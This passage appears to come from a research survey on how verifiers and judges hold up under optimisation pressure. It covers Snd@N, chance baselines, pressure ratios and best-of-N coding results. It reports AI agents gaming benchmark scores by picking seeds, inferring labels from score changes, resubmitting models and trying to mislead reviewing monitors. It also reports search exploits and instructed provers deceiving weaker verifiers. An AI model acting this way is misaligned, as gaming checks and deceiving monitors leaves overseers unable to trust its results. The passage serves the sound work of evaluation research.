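Applying any strictly increasing function to a verifier's scores leaves Snd@N unchanged, because selection depends only on the ranking. Evaluators can therefore compare a judge that scores from 0 to 100 directly with a reward model whose scores have no fixed range. Rounding can change Snd@N, because it creates ties. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and two thirds of the pairs it scored were tied. Evaluators should break ties at random, or the order of the candidates in a file may decide the result. Landesberg's judge achieved 61% of the possible improvement over random choice when it compared two answers directly,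 but 21% when it scored the same answers separately.

### The chance curve

Snd@N has no fixed score for a useless verifier. With one candidate there is nothing to choose, so every verifier scores 1 at N = 1. Above that, a verifier that picks at random is right with probability p, the share of correct candidates, while coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Its score is

c_N = p / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

| N | Random choice, p = 0.2 | Random choice, p = 0.5 | Random choice, p = 0.8 |
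|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

A summary score of 0.85 might therefore mean that a verifier is good or that the problems are easy. Reddy and Karmakar report areas of 0.81 and 0.86 for their weaker and stronger judges on real code. Guessing would score close to both if four fifths of the candidates were correct. The chance level was probably lower, because they excluded problems on which all candidates received the same reference score, but readers can't tell from the areas alone how much better than guessing the judges were.

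A falling curve is ambiguous for the same reason. The chance curve falls as N rises because coverage improves, although random choice gets no worse. Reddy and Karmakar predict that every judge's Snd@N will fall by at least 0.10 between N = 2 and N = 256 on tasks with a single-sample accuracy between 0.3 and 0.7. If half the candidates are correct, random choice alone lowers Snd@N by 0.17 over that range. A judge that chose at random would therefore confirm the prediction, even though optimisation could not mislead it.

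The remedy is to measure the gain over random choice as a share of the largest possible gain. Landesberg calls this share recovery, and it follows from the two curves:

recovery = (Snd@N − c_N) / (1 − c_N).

Recovery is 0 for random choice, 1 for perfect choice and negative for a verifier that does worse than guessing. For best-of-N, Wen and colleagues used the same ratio. An Snd@16 of 0.85 corresponds to a recovery of 81% if a fifth of the candidates are correct, but only 25% if four fifths are. In the example with four candidates, recovery is 0 for N = 2, −50% for N = 3 and −100% for N = 4. It is undefined at N = 1, which excludes the point that every verifier gets automatically.

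Recovery also solves the problem that Snd@N depends on where the reference score's zero is set. Adding a constant to every reference score moves Snd@N towards 1 without changing any choice, but the constant cancels out of recovery. The problem doesn't arise in the Gaussian model because average quality there is zero by definition, so random choice scores 0 for every N above 1.

Calculating the chance curve requires the accuracy on each problem, because average accuracy does not determine it. If every problem has p = 0.2, random choice scores 0.21 on Snd@16. If half the problems have p = 0.4 and the rest have no correct candidates, average accuracy is the same but random choice scores 0.40.

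Even a corrected score should be reported with separate results for each band of difficulty. Problems with few correct candidates are the hardest test of a verifier, and good results on many easy problems can obscure poor results on these in an average. Averaging over N also obscures how the score changes as N grows. Across 13 values from N = 1 to N = 4,096, a verifier whose Snd@N is perfect up to 1,024 and then drops to zero has a mean of 0.85, the same as one that stays near 0.83 from N = 2 onwards.

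### What other measures detect

No single measure detects every fault. The table shows how four measures respond to four simple faults, assuming that the distribution distance uses standardised scores.

| Fault in the verifier | Snd@N | Hacking gap | Distribution distance | Precision at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score is too high by the same amount | No change | Rises | No change | Usually falls |
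| The right scores are attached to the wrong answers | Falls | Rises | No change | Falls |
| One very rare type of wrong answer gets the top score | Falls at large N | Rises at large N | Changes under strong pressure | Barely changes |
| Wrong answers pass on problems with no correct candidate | No change | Rises | May change | Falls |

The last row shows a serious limitation of Snd@N as a measure of soundness. Best-of-N always submits a candidate. If no candidate is correct, the numerator and denominator of Snd@N are both zero for that problem, whether the verifier rejects every candidate or confidently accepts one. A benchmark of false theorems or unsolved problems should therefore report how often the verifier accepts any candidate. Precision at a fixed threshold covers this case when the benchmark includes such problems, but it ignores the order of the accepted answers. It also varies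 with p, so it too needs separate results by difficulty.

Unlike Snd@N, the hacking gap can be tracked during training, but it requires both scores to be on the same scale and mixes ranking errors with calibration errors. Reddy and Karmakar recalibrated a judge by fitting an increasing function from its scores to the results of running the code. This could not improve the judge's choices, because an increasing function keeps the answers in the same order. The average error on new problems fell by 30%. But the judge had been too pessimistic on average, so the correction raised its scores, and the gap on the answers it overrated most grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

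The sign of the gap can mislead as well. In another of their experiments, Reddy and Karmakar showed a judge a record of its past errors, and the gap fell, as their pre-registered criterion required. It fell because the judge, which had already been underrating the code, now underrated it more, and its average absolute error rose from 0.33 to 0.46. They concluded that such criteria should use absolute error.

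Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turn the gap into a summary score. They fit the best-of-N parabola of Gao and colleagues to the reference score f and the proxy score g, as functions of the square root of the KL divergence, and compute

γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f).

A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. Across 14 reward models, γ explained more than 70% of the variance in results on mathematics problems after PPO. Its link with best-of-64 results on MATH-500 is less surprising, since γ itself comes from best-of-N selection on those problems.

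Measuring γ took more than 500,000 model calls per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for accuracy tests that could predict it with fewer calls. One of the 16 designs they compared sets human solutions against wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without preference training, as RewardBench does for mathematics. It explained only 3% of the variance in γ for one generator. The human solutions were much shorter than typical machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell the answers apart without judging correctness. A design with three correct and three incorrect answers from a variety of models explained 94%. But the designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results, and Kim and colleagues warn against making γ the goal of benchmark design.

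Average scores can also hide a disagreement about the best answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, standardise the proxy and reference scores and compare their distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar scores are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. They computed it on 2,000 held-out instructions after every 300 training steps. The discrepancy first shrank and then grew again at high KL divergence, revealing differences that the average scores had missed. Because the statistic doesn't pair the scores answer by answer, it can be zero even if the proxy gives high scores to the wrong answers.

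All of these measures depend on what the reference score includes. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot training in which the success rate rose while one type of failure became more common. A reference score based only on success would show steady improvement. When some errors matter much more than others, a benchmark should count them separately at each level of pressure.

### Errors in reading the curves

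Candidate answers to the same problem share its difficulty, so a thousand answers to ten problems give much less information than a thousand answers to a thousand problems. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole problems, keeping all the answers to each one together. Landesberg does this 1,000 times. The points on a curve usually come from the same pool of answers, so their errors are correlated too, and a smooth curve is weak evidence of precision.

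The effective sample can be much smaller than the benchmark. Reddy and Karmakar excluded half of the problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and 89% of those from HumanEval, which left 60 and 18 problems respectively. All the candidates for each excluded problem had the same reference score, so these problems provide no information about selection. However, the result then describes only the remaining problems.

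Looking for a decline introduces a further bias. In one pre-registered test, Reddy and Karmakar planned to conclude that a verifier had declined if the quality of its choices at the largest N was below the highest quality at any N. The curve for each task had 13 noisy points. If true quality were constant and the errors independent and normally distributed, the last point would be below the maximum 12 times out of 13, by an average of about 1.7 standard deviations. Shared errors reduce the bias but don't remove it. They declared the criterion invalid. Comparing N = 1,024 directly with N = 4,096 showed that quality had risen.

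A later training experiment used a similar rule: the criterion for over-optimisation included a final reference score at least 0.03 below its peak. A model trained on a fixed reward model easily met this condition, falling from 0.62 to 0.06. But a model trained on the reference standard itself, the actual test results, also fell from a peak of 0.69 to 0.46. The rule therefore can't distinguish over-optimisation from noise or other instability in training. The first model's fall is convincing evidence of over-optimisation because it was large and the proxy score rose at the same time.

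A sounder test is to fix two values of N in advance and compare the results problem by problem. If the evaluator doesn't know where the peak is, they can find it on half the problems and measure the decline on the other half.

### The RSR-Bench specification

Reddy and Karmakar propose RSR-Bench (for "reality-settled reasoning"), a benchmark built around Snd@N. They specify the benchmark and argue for building it, but their experiments use synthetic programs and existing coding problems.

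The specification calls for tens of thousands of claims from science, engineering and forecasting. Each claim has a date by which its truth will be known and a mechanical way to check it. Later replications settle scientific claims, running the code settles claims about software performance, and events settle forecasts. The organisers freeze the source material at a date T and use only outcomes from after T, so the answers cannot be in the material that systems work from. The specification also calls for tasks at several levels of difficulty and a range of selection pressures. It suggests starting an adversarial section with programs that judges have badly overrated.

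The benchmark scores verifiers with Snd@N against the settled outcomes. Systems that produce claims attach a probability to each one, and the benchmark scores these probabilities with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief. Such a system could still score well by choosing easy claims, so the benchmark also has to score resolution, which is how far the forecasts usefully depart from the base rate.

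The recipe doesn't specify where the N candidates come from. A coding problem can have thousands of different solutions, each of which passes or fails, but a yes-or-no forecast has only two possible answers, so drawing more samples mostly repeats them. To apply real selection pressure, the organisers would need to ask questions with many distinct answers or let the verifier choose among many separate claims. In the second design, a verifier could score well by picking obviously true claims, so the organisers would have to match the claims for difficulty.

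## Sources of pressure and how to check that it was applied

If a test finds no gaming, the verifier may be robust, or the test may have put no real pressure on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model against a model judge known to accept a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of maths problems. After 300 training steps, the language model had not exploited the judge. But only 5 of its 76,800 answers were junk of the kinds the researchers were tracking, so the judge had almost no chance to reward any. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model to give such answers occasionally, it exploited the same judge in all three runs on hard problems.

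Lyu and colleagues define exposure as the rate at which a generator produces a flaw multiplied by the rate at which the verifier accepts it. When exposure is close to zero, a clean result is evidence about what the generator tends to produce but provides hardly any evidence about the verifier.

Deliberate attempts to break something can miss its flaws. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) notes that one valid input that makes a program fail proves the program wrong, but failing to find such an input doesn't prove it right. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one model to attack another's economic proofs, warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both models accept it.

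### Four ways to apply pressure

| Source of pressure | Main cost | Failures it can find | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Many answers, each fairly cheap | Errors that the generator already makes now and then | Very rare errors, and exploits that take several steps |
| Search that sees the score | Several times more tokens per attempt | Exploits that a system can build up in stages | Exploits that need a longer search or better feedback |
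| An adversary told to deceive | A prompt and a few hundred attempts | Deceptions within the generator's ability | Deceptions that the prompt doesn't suggest |
| Access to the verifier before submission | Verifier queries and a separate hidden test | Selective reporting, and answers leaked by the score | Errors that the verifier and the hidden test share |

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares the tokens used by sampling and by evolutionary search, in which a model repeatedly edits the programs that have scored best so far. A fresh sample used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens and an edit used 16,000 to 39,000, because the prompt for an edit includes the current program and some earlier ones. Studies that allow both methods the same number of attempts therefore give evolutionary search about six times the compute. With equal numbers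 of tokens, and excluding programs that cheated, evolutionary search beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three, which were all on one geometry problem.

Independent sampling can only reveal flaws that the generator already produces. If a flaw appears in a fraction q of answers, it takes about 3/q samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 30,000 samples for a flaw that appears once in 10,000 answers. Selection alone can pick out samples that look deceptive, but it cannot improve on them.

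Search can find an exploit and then spread it. In one task from the study by Oved and colleagues, programs had to schedule 300 transactions, and the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit. When the researchers re-ran the programs and required complete schedules, search's largest advantage over sampling on this task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.04. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a second agent inspect each accepted program and prevent any that uses an exploit from being used to generate new ones. This protects the search, but a benchmark of the verifier should still count the exploits.

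The search also has to run long enough. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. The search exploited gaps in its evaluator twice, once as late as iteration 1,264.

Feedback helps when the verifier is exact. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), a model that saw full scores produced 85 verified programs per million tokens, compared with 38 for one that saw no earlier results.

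Telling a model to deceive the verifier takes much less compute than running a search until it produces deception. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) includes a "sneaky" prover instructed to write a subtly flawed solution that the verifier will trust. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It succeeded on 12 of 198 questions (6.1%). When also told that the verifier was a smaller model, it succeeded on 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper notes that testing two strategies cannot bound what every possible prover might achieve.

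The result can depend almost entirely on which deception the prompt asks for. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tests a procedure that re-runs an AI system to check whether a recorded output is genuine. The procedure caught every attempt by an adversary to pass off an answer to a different question, but only 3 of 29 attempts to pass off a confident wrong answer to the right question. With a larger sample, it caught 2 of 29.

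If a system can query the verifier before it submits, more detailed replies let it learn more. A plain pass or fail conveys at most one bit, so ten replies can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web services, let agents run the final tests before submitting but told them only whether they had passed and, if not, at which stage they had failed. This raised success rates without making the benchmark easy. One agent gave up after its ninth failure, although it had queries left. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) argues that hiding every test on very long software tasks can force the organisers to write over-specific instructions. Most of its tasks therefore have visible tests for development and stricter hidden ones for the final score.

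### The pressure ratio

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, measured the pressure on a verifier before drawing conclusions about its robustness. Their agent is a language model that designs machine-learning pipelines. It chooses the input features, the type of model and the settings, and it states its reasons. The verifier, called the Rationale Consistency Score (RCS), contradicts each reason and re-runs the pipeline. If the agent claims that a feature matters, for example, the verifier removes that feature, retrains the model and measures how far accuracy falls. For n claims,

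RCS = (1/n) × Σ max(0, Q − Q_i),

where Q is the pipeline's accuracy and Q_i its accuracy after the verifier contradicts claim i. The score measures whether the stated reasons matter to the result. A poor pipeline can score well.

The search tries to maximise Q + λ × RCS, where λ is the weight on the verifier. The pressure ratio is

ρ = (mean of λ × RCS over the run) / (standard deviation of Q over the run).

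If ρ is far below 1, the verifier adds too little to the objective, compared with ordinary differences in accuracy, to steer the search.

Lee and colleagues looked for four failure modes. The verifier may be silent, giving no usable measurement, or untested, because its weight is too small to matter. The agent may raise its average by stating fewer claims (claim minimisation), or it may query the verifier in advance and keep only the claims that pass (oracle exploitation). The experiments used a single commercial language model and covered six tasks, including credit scoring, butterfly identification and electricity prices, with three random seeds each.

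In the system's normal configuration, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.089. Silence was uncommon, at no more than 9.3% of measurements on any task, but the verifier was essentially untested, partly because a rule reduced the weight λ when accuracy was low. On the credit task, this rule cut the average weight from 0.088 to 0.030, so the nominal weight overstated the pressure.

The ratio does not measure any influence outside the objective, and this system also used RCS to choose between final pipelines of nearly equal accuracy. On product description classification, the task with the lowest ρ, test accuracy was 0.79 without the verifier and 0.68 with it. Either the verifier affected accuracy in a way that ρ does not measure, or three seeds were too few. The ratio also rises when accuracy varies little. Because its numerator is a mean, a verifier that gave every pipeline the same high score would have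 a large ρ but no effect on selection.

A more direct check is to remove the verifier's term and see whether the search would have picked a different one of the pipelines it tried. In normal use, removing the term changed the choice in 5 of 18 runs, always between pipelines with equal validation accuracy. At the second-highest weight tested, it changed the choice in 14 of 18, and the pipeline chosen with the term had validation accuracy up to 0.21 lower. This result is much better evidence of pressure than ρ alone.

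### Claim minimisation and capability controls

Because RCS is an average over claims, an agent can raise it by leaving out claims that don't affect accuracy. Suppose a pipeline has eight claims. Four affect accuracy, and contradicting each of them lowers it by 0.04. The drops sum to 0.16, so RCS is 0.16/8 = 0.020. Leaving out one of the other four claims raises RCS to 0.16/7 = 0.023, a 14% increase, although the pipeline is the same. Leaving out all four doubles RCS to 0.040.

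The agent also has an incentive to leave out true and useful claims, because removing any claim with a below-average effect raises the average. If the four effects were 0.10, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the agent would score highest, at 0.10, by stating only the first. Using the sum instead would let the agent add claims without risk, because no claim can contribute less than zero. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims separately from the score.

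The pressure ratio, ρ, measures how strong the incentive is. Dropping one inert claim out of n raises the objective by about ρ/(n − 1) standard deviations of accuracy. On the credit task in normal use, with ρ = 0.012 and about 12 claims, the gain is roughly 0.001 standard deviations, which is too small to affect any search. At the highest weight tested, with ρ = 11.6 and 11 claims, the gain is about 1.2 standard deviations.

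Lee and colleagues, however, found no significant downward trend in the number of claims on any of the six tasks, even though they raised the weight until ρ reached 41.7 on one task and 63.7 on another. A different search algorithm with about twice as many iterations gave the same result.

A capability control tested whether the agent could shorten its lists at all. Its prompt explained the averaging rule and told the agent to state fewer claims while preserving accuracy. The lists shrank by 18% to 35% on four tasks and hardly changed on the other two. The agent could therefore produce shorter lists on at least four tasks, but the search had not found them.

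Lee and colleagues attribute this mostly to the experiment's design and don't present it as evidence of robustness. The feedback never included the number of claims, and no run had more than 38 proposals. Unlike the formula, the working version of RCS tests three or more feature claims together by removing some of the features at once, so dropping a claim may leave the score unchanged. The figure of 1.2 standard deviations is therefore an upper limit. With 15 runs per task, the statistical tests could detect only large trends. A stronger experiment would first delete claims from a fixed pipeline to confirm that the score rises, then show the claim count to the search.

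A capability control checks only the generator. One way to check the rest of the experiment is to plant a flaw that the search or training should find. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer in the wrong format, and their training run began exploiting it at step 150. If it had not, their clean results with other judges would have meant little.

### When the agent can query the verifier

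In another experiment, the agent could ask up to four times per proposal how much accuracy would fall without a given feature. Lee and colleagues decided in advance to treat it as a sign of selective reporting if the agent made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. This happened on four of the six tasks, though most of the changes were small enough to be noise.

On the credit task, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, which alone would have looked like an improvement, but RCS on data the search had not used (held-out RCS) fell from 0.034 to 0.016. On a synthetic dataset, the number of claims per proposal fell from 25.6 to 14.8 and held-out RCS from 0.188 to 0.095, but results varied widely between seeds. On the product descriptions, both held-out RCS and the pass rate fell. Held-out RCS barely changed on the other three tasks.

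The scoring rules may explain part of the decline. If a pipeline uses ten features or fewer, the verifier counts each fall in accuracy as at most 0.02. When the agent had access, this cap applied to all three final pipelines on the credit task and two of three on the synthetic dataset. It applied to none of the pipelines in the comparison group.

The measurements are also noisy. When the researchers ran one configuration twice with the same seeds, held-out RCS in the second run was between 0.61 and 2.71 times its value in the first, depending on the task. They treat ratios below 0.61 as outside the noise, which includes all three declines. But the order of the runs is arbitrary, and swapping them would lower that limit to 0.37, leaving only the decline on product descriptions, to 0.35 times the original value, outside the noise. On the credit task, however, the two runs differed by only 6%.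 The experiment therefore gives good reason to measure faithfulness on held-out data whenever an agent can query its verifier, but it is weak evidence of how much harm that access does.

### Automated alignment researchers

Two studies from Anthropic and its fellows programme in 2026 applied far more pressure, by having AI agents search for research methods that score well on a benchmark. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave nine agents the task of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, from 0 for matching the weak model to 1 for matching a strong model trained on true labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods.

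The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had expected. Some tried many random seeds and built on the best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the true label from whether the score rose. On maths problems, they found that the most common answer was often right. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score.

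Unlimited scoring had in effect turned the test set into a validation set, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so 0.97 probably overstates the gain. The test set did include questions from different sources, but these don't always expose shortcuts, since on maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on them. Entirely new datasets were a stricter check. The best chat-preference method carried over to both maths and coding, while another worked on maths but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods with a production model, the improvement was within the noise.

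*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) closed several of these loopholes. Its agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery of users. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. The operating system blocked access to an additional held-out benchmark. The final check was Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another.

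The original version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases, and the audit results were mostly consistent with this.

Using several benchmarks was important. When the agents optimised a single test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model processes), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two similar tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always lead to a better audit result. For deception, the audit rated the median method at 5.4 and the winner at 5.7 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, a difference within the margin of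 error.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten methods imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and eight tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals, with some overlap. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its behaviour. The count includes only attempts the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where research is hard to supervise, agents may produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody detects, even if they don't intend sabotage.

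Rules against side effects also disqualified many submissions. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 points but refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 failed the one on refusals.

The main experiments used a weaker check on general ability. A method failed only if a score fell by more than the margin of error, roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten still passed. The original paper describes the methods as preserving general capability, and the revised version describes them as "largely preserving" it.

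## Results when the best of many samples is selected

Best-of-N selection is the easiest form of optimisation pressure to measure. The cleanest experiments use small artificial programming languages, where running a program shows whether it is correct.

### Synthetic programs

Reddy and Karmakar began with a language of six instructions that act on a single integer: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. Each of 60 tasks has a hidden program of four instructions. A candidate program's reference score is the share of eight test inputs on which its output matches the hidden program's. The verifier is a linear model that predicts this score without running the program, using its length and how often each instruction and each adjacent pair of instructions occurs. For each task, the verifier learned from 1,000 random programs with known scores.

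A random program scored 0.079 on average. Running the candidates and selecting the best raised the score to 0.831 at N = 2,048. When the linear model was the verifier, the score peaked near N = 512 and ended at 0.104. Snd@N, the score of the verifier's choice relative to the best candidate, fell from 1.00 at N = 1 to 0.64 at N = 16, 0.31 at N = 512 and 0.13 at N = 2,048. Random choice would have given a Snd@N of about 0.10 at N = 2,048, so selection with the verifier gave only about 3% of the possible improvement over chance. The drop from the peak is less certain than the low final score, because the largest N equalled the pool size and the last point rests on a single choice per task.

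Reddy and Karmakar then ran a larger replication, registering their predictions in advance. It used 120 tasks with 16 test inputs each, and a language of ten instructions with about ten billion possible programs. They also added a stronger verifier, a set of decision trees whose 359 features include the positions of instructions and many sequences of three instructions. This verifier's predictions correlated with the reference scores at about 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the linear model.

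This time the weak verifier levelled off. Its choices scored 0.191 at N = 256 and 0.184 at N = 4,096, a difference well within the noise. The strong verifier's choices kept improving and reached 0.357 at N = 4,096, significantly better than at N = 1,024. But Snd@4,096 was only 0.32 for the weak verifier and 0.59 for the strong one, because the best candidate in the sample improved faster than either verifier's choice.

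The features are a likely explanation. The linear model gives the same score to any two programs with the same length and the same counts, even if their instructions are ordered differently. Once a sample contains enough programs with the highest-scoring counts, selecting harder achieves little. The strong verifier also uses position and longer sequences, so its ranking can stay informative under harder selection. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it does not account for why the same shallow type of verifier declined in the smaller language. The replication changed the language, the number of test inputs and the amount of training data together.

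Three of the ten registered predictions failed, all about selection. The failed predictions were that the weak verifier's choices would get worse at large N, that the formula N^(1/ρ²) would be accurate at practical budgets, and that a verifier's correlation with the reference score would predict its Snd@N. Snd@4,096 was lower than the correlation on 76% of tasks, although tasks with a higher correlation tended to have a higher Snd@4,096. A fourth prediction, that the strong verifier would also decline, used the biased criterion discussed earlier.

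### Judges that read code without running it

Simple verifiers of this kind did much worse on real code. Reddy and Karmakar trained one on surface features of the human-written solutions to half of the MBPP problems and tested it on the other half. Its Snd@N fell from 0.325 at N = 4 to 0.016 at N = 256, and a version with decision trees reached only 0.052. A single verifier had to cover every problem here, whereas each task in the synthetic experiments had its own.

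Language models did far better as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 to 48 programs for each problem. Haiku 4.5 (the weaker judge) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the stronger judge) then scored the code by reading it. The benchmarks' unit tests provided the reference score. Between N = 2 and N = 32, the weaker judge's Snd@N fell from 0.835 to 0.729 on MBPP and from 0.889 to 0.750 on HumanEval. The stronger judge's fell from 0.855 to 0.821, a drop that was not statistically significant.

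Some of each fall reflects rising coverage and would also occur if programs were chosen at random. Comparing the two judges avoids this problem because they scored the same programs. At N = 32, the stronger judge's choices had reference scores about 13% higher than the weaker judge's. The weaker judge's decline was concentrated in the hardest third of the problems, while the stronger judge showed no such pattern. With only 60 problems, though, the test could easily have missed a modest decline in the stronger judge.

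These results cover a narrow range of difficulty because they exclude the many problems on which all of Haiku's programs scored the same. Reddy and Karmakar attribute these ties to the benchmarks being too easy for the generator. They say the most important untested case is large-scale training on tasks at the limit of the judge's ability.

### Overrated samples and instructed deception

Reddy and Karmakar used the same pools of programs to measure how far a judge can overrate honest work. For each problem, they took 32 ordinary samples and picked the one that the judge overrated most. With the weaker judge, the average hacking gap was +0.53. On 13% of the problems where results varied, at least one honest program scored 0.8 or more with the judge and 0.2 or less on the tests. A model told to write subtly wrong code that the judge would accept produced an average gap of −0.21.

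The paper concludes that the pressure on model judges comes from selection and not from persuasion, but it acknowledges that its deception test was invalid. The supposedly wrong programs were mostly right, with an average reference score of 0.839, about the same as honest code. The gap between the judge's score and the reference score was negative because the judge tended to underrate code in general, including these programs. In a second attempt, the adversary saw the judge's score and revised its program four times. The judge's score fell from 0.68 to 0.57 and the reference score from 0.88 to 0.73, so the revisions made the code worse without making it more convincing.

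A valid test would run the adversary's programs first and show the judge only those that fail. A model instructed to deceive can sometimes succeed, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it persuaded a smaller model to accept wrong science answers in the experiment described earlier.

The +0.53 measures the worst error available in the pool, which matters for search and training, but it overstates the average harm from best-of-32. Picking the most overrated program requires the test results, which a system using best-of-N doesn't have. Such a system submits the program with the highest judge score, which may well be correct. The largest of 32 noisy differences will also usually be well above zero, even if the judge has no bias. The stronger judge had an even larger maximum gap, +0.63, although its selections were better.

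### Unit tests and the strength of the generator

Running generated code against tests catches some errors but not all. In their 2024 study, Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on extended tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For several weak models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so they could not match it however many attempts they made. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

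Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct submission 1 point and subtracted between 0 and 8 points for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though the scoring didn't penalise extra attempts themselves. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the problems at all. At low penalties, the best number varied widely. The share of wrong submissions rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference. They don't estimate how much harm a wrong program does in practice, so their results show how the best number of attempts depends on the penalty but are not a recommendation for a particular number.

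In October 2026 Iyengar published a much broader analysis of existing samples from seven benchmarks, 26 models and 175 software agents. Most of the generators with repeated samples are older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o. One result looks like the opposite of the 2024 finding. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

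Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose a weak model is right in 10% of its attempts and a strong one in 85%, and that the tests accept every correct program. If the tests also accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's figure is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests accept a larger share of them.

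Verifiers that give a score may accept more wrong answers from larger generators because of where the threshold is set. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When he set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would produce. A fixed test suite has no threshold to adjust, so its error rates need to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

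Thresholds can also do harm when there are few attempts. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, each with hidden tests that check whether a patch is correct. When a 32-billion-parameter agent made one attempt per issue, submitting only the patches that a model rated at least 50% likely to be correct cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter rejected some correct patches, and there was no second attempt to replace them. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch did better than any threshold tested.

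### Mistakes that the generator and verifier share

Extra samples don't help much if most judges accept the same wrong answers, as they did for a third of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers on MATH-500 in Iyengar's analysis. Weaver, a score that combines many judges and reward models, partly avoided this problem. The answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time when chosen from 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% for the judges' verdicts. But on GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single judge call, at 46% to 49%. A verifier's rank on one subject is therefore poor evidence of its rank on another.

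Majority voting needs no verifier but has a similar weakness. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that the method's accuracy depends on whether the model's most common answer is correct. Drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to select that answer, even when it is wrong.

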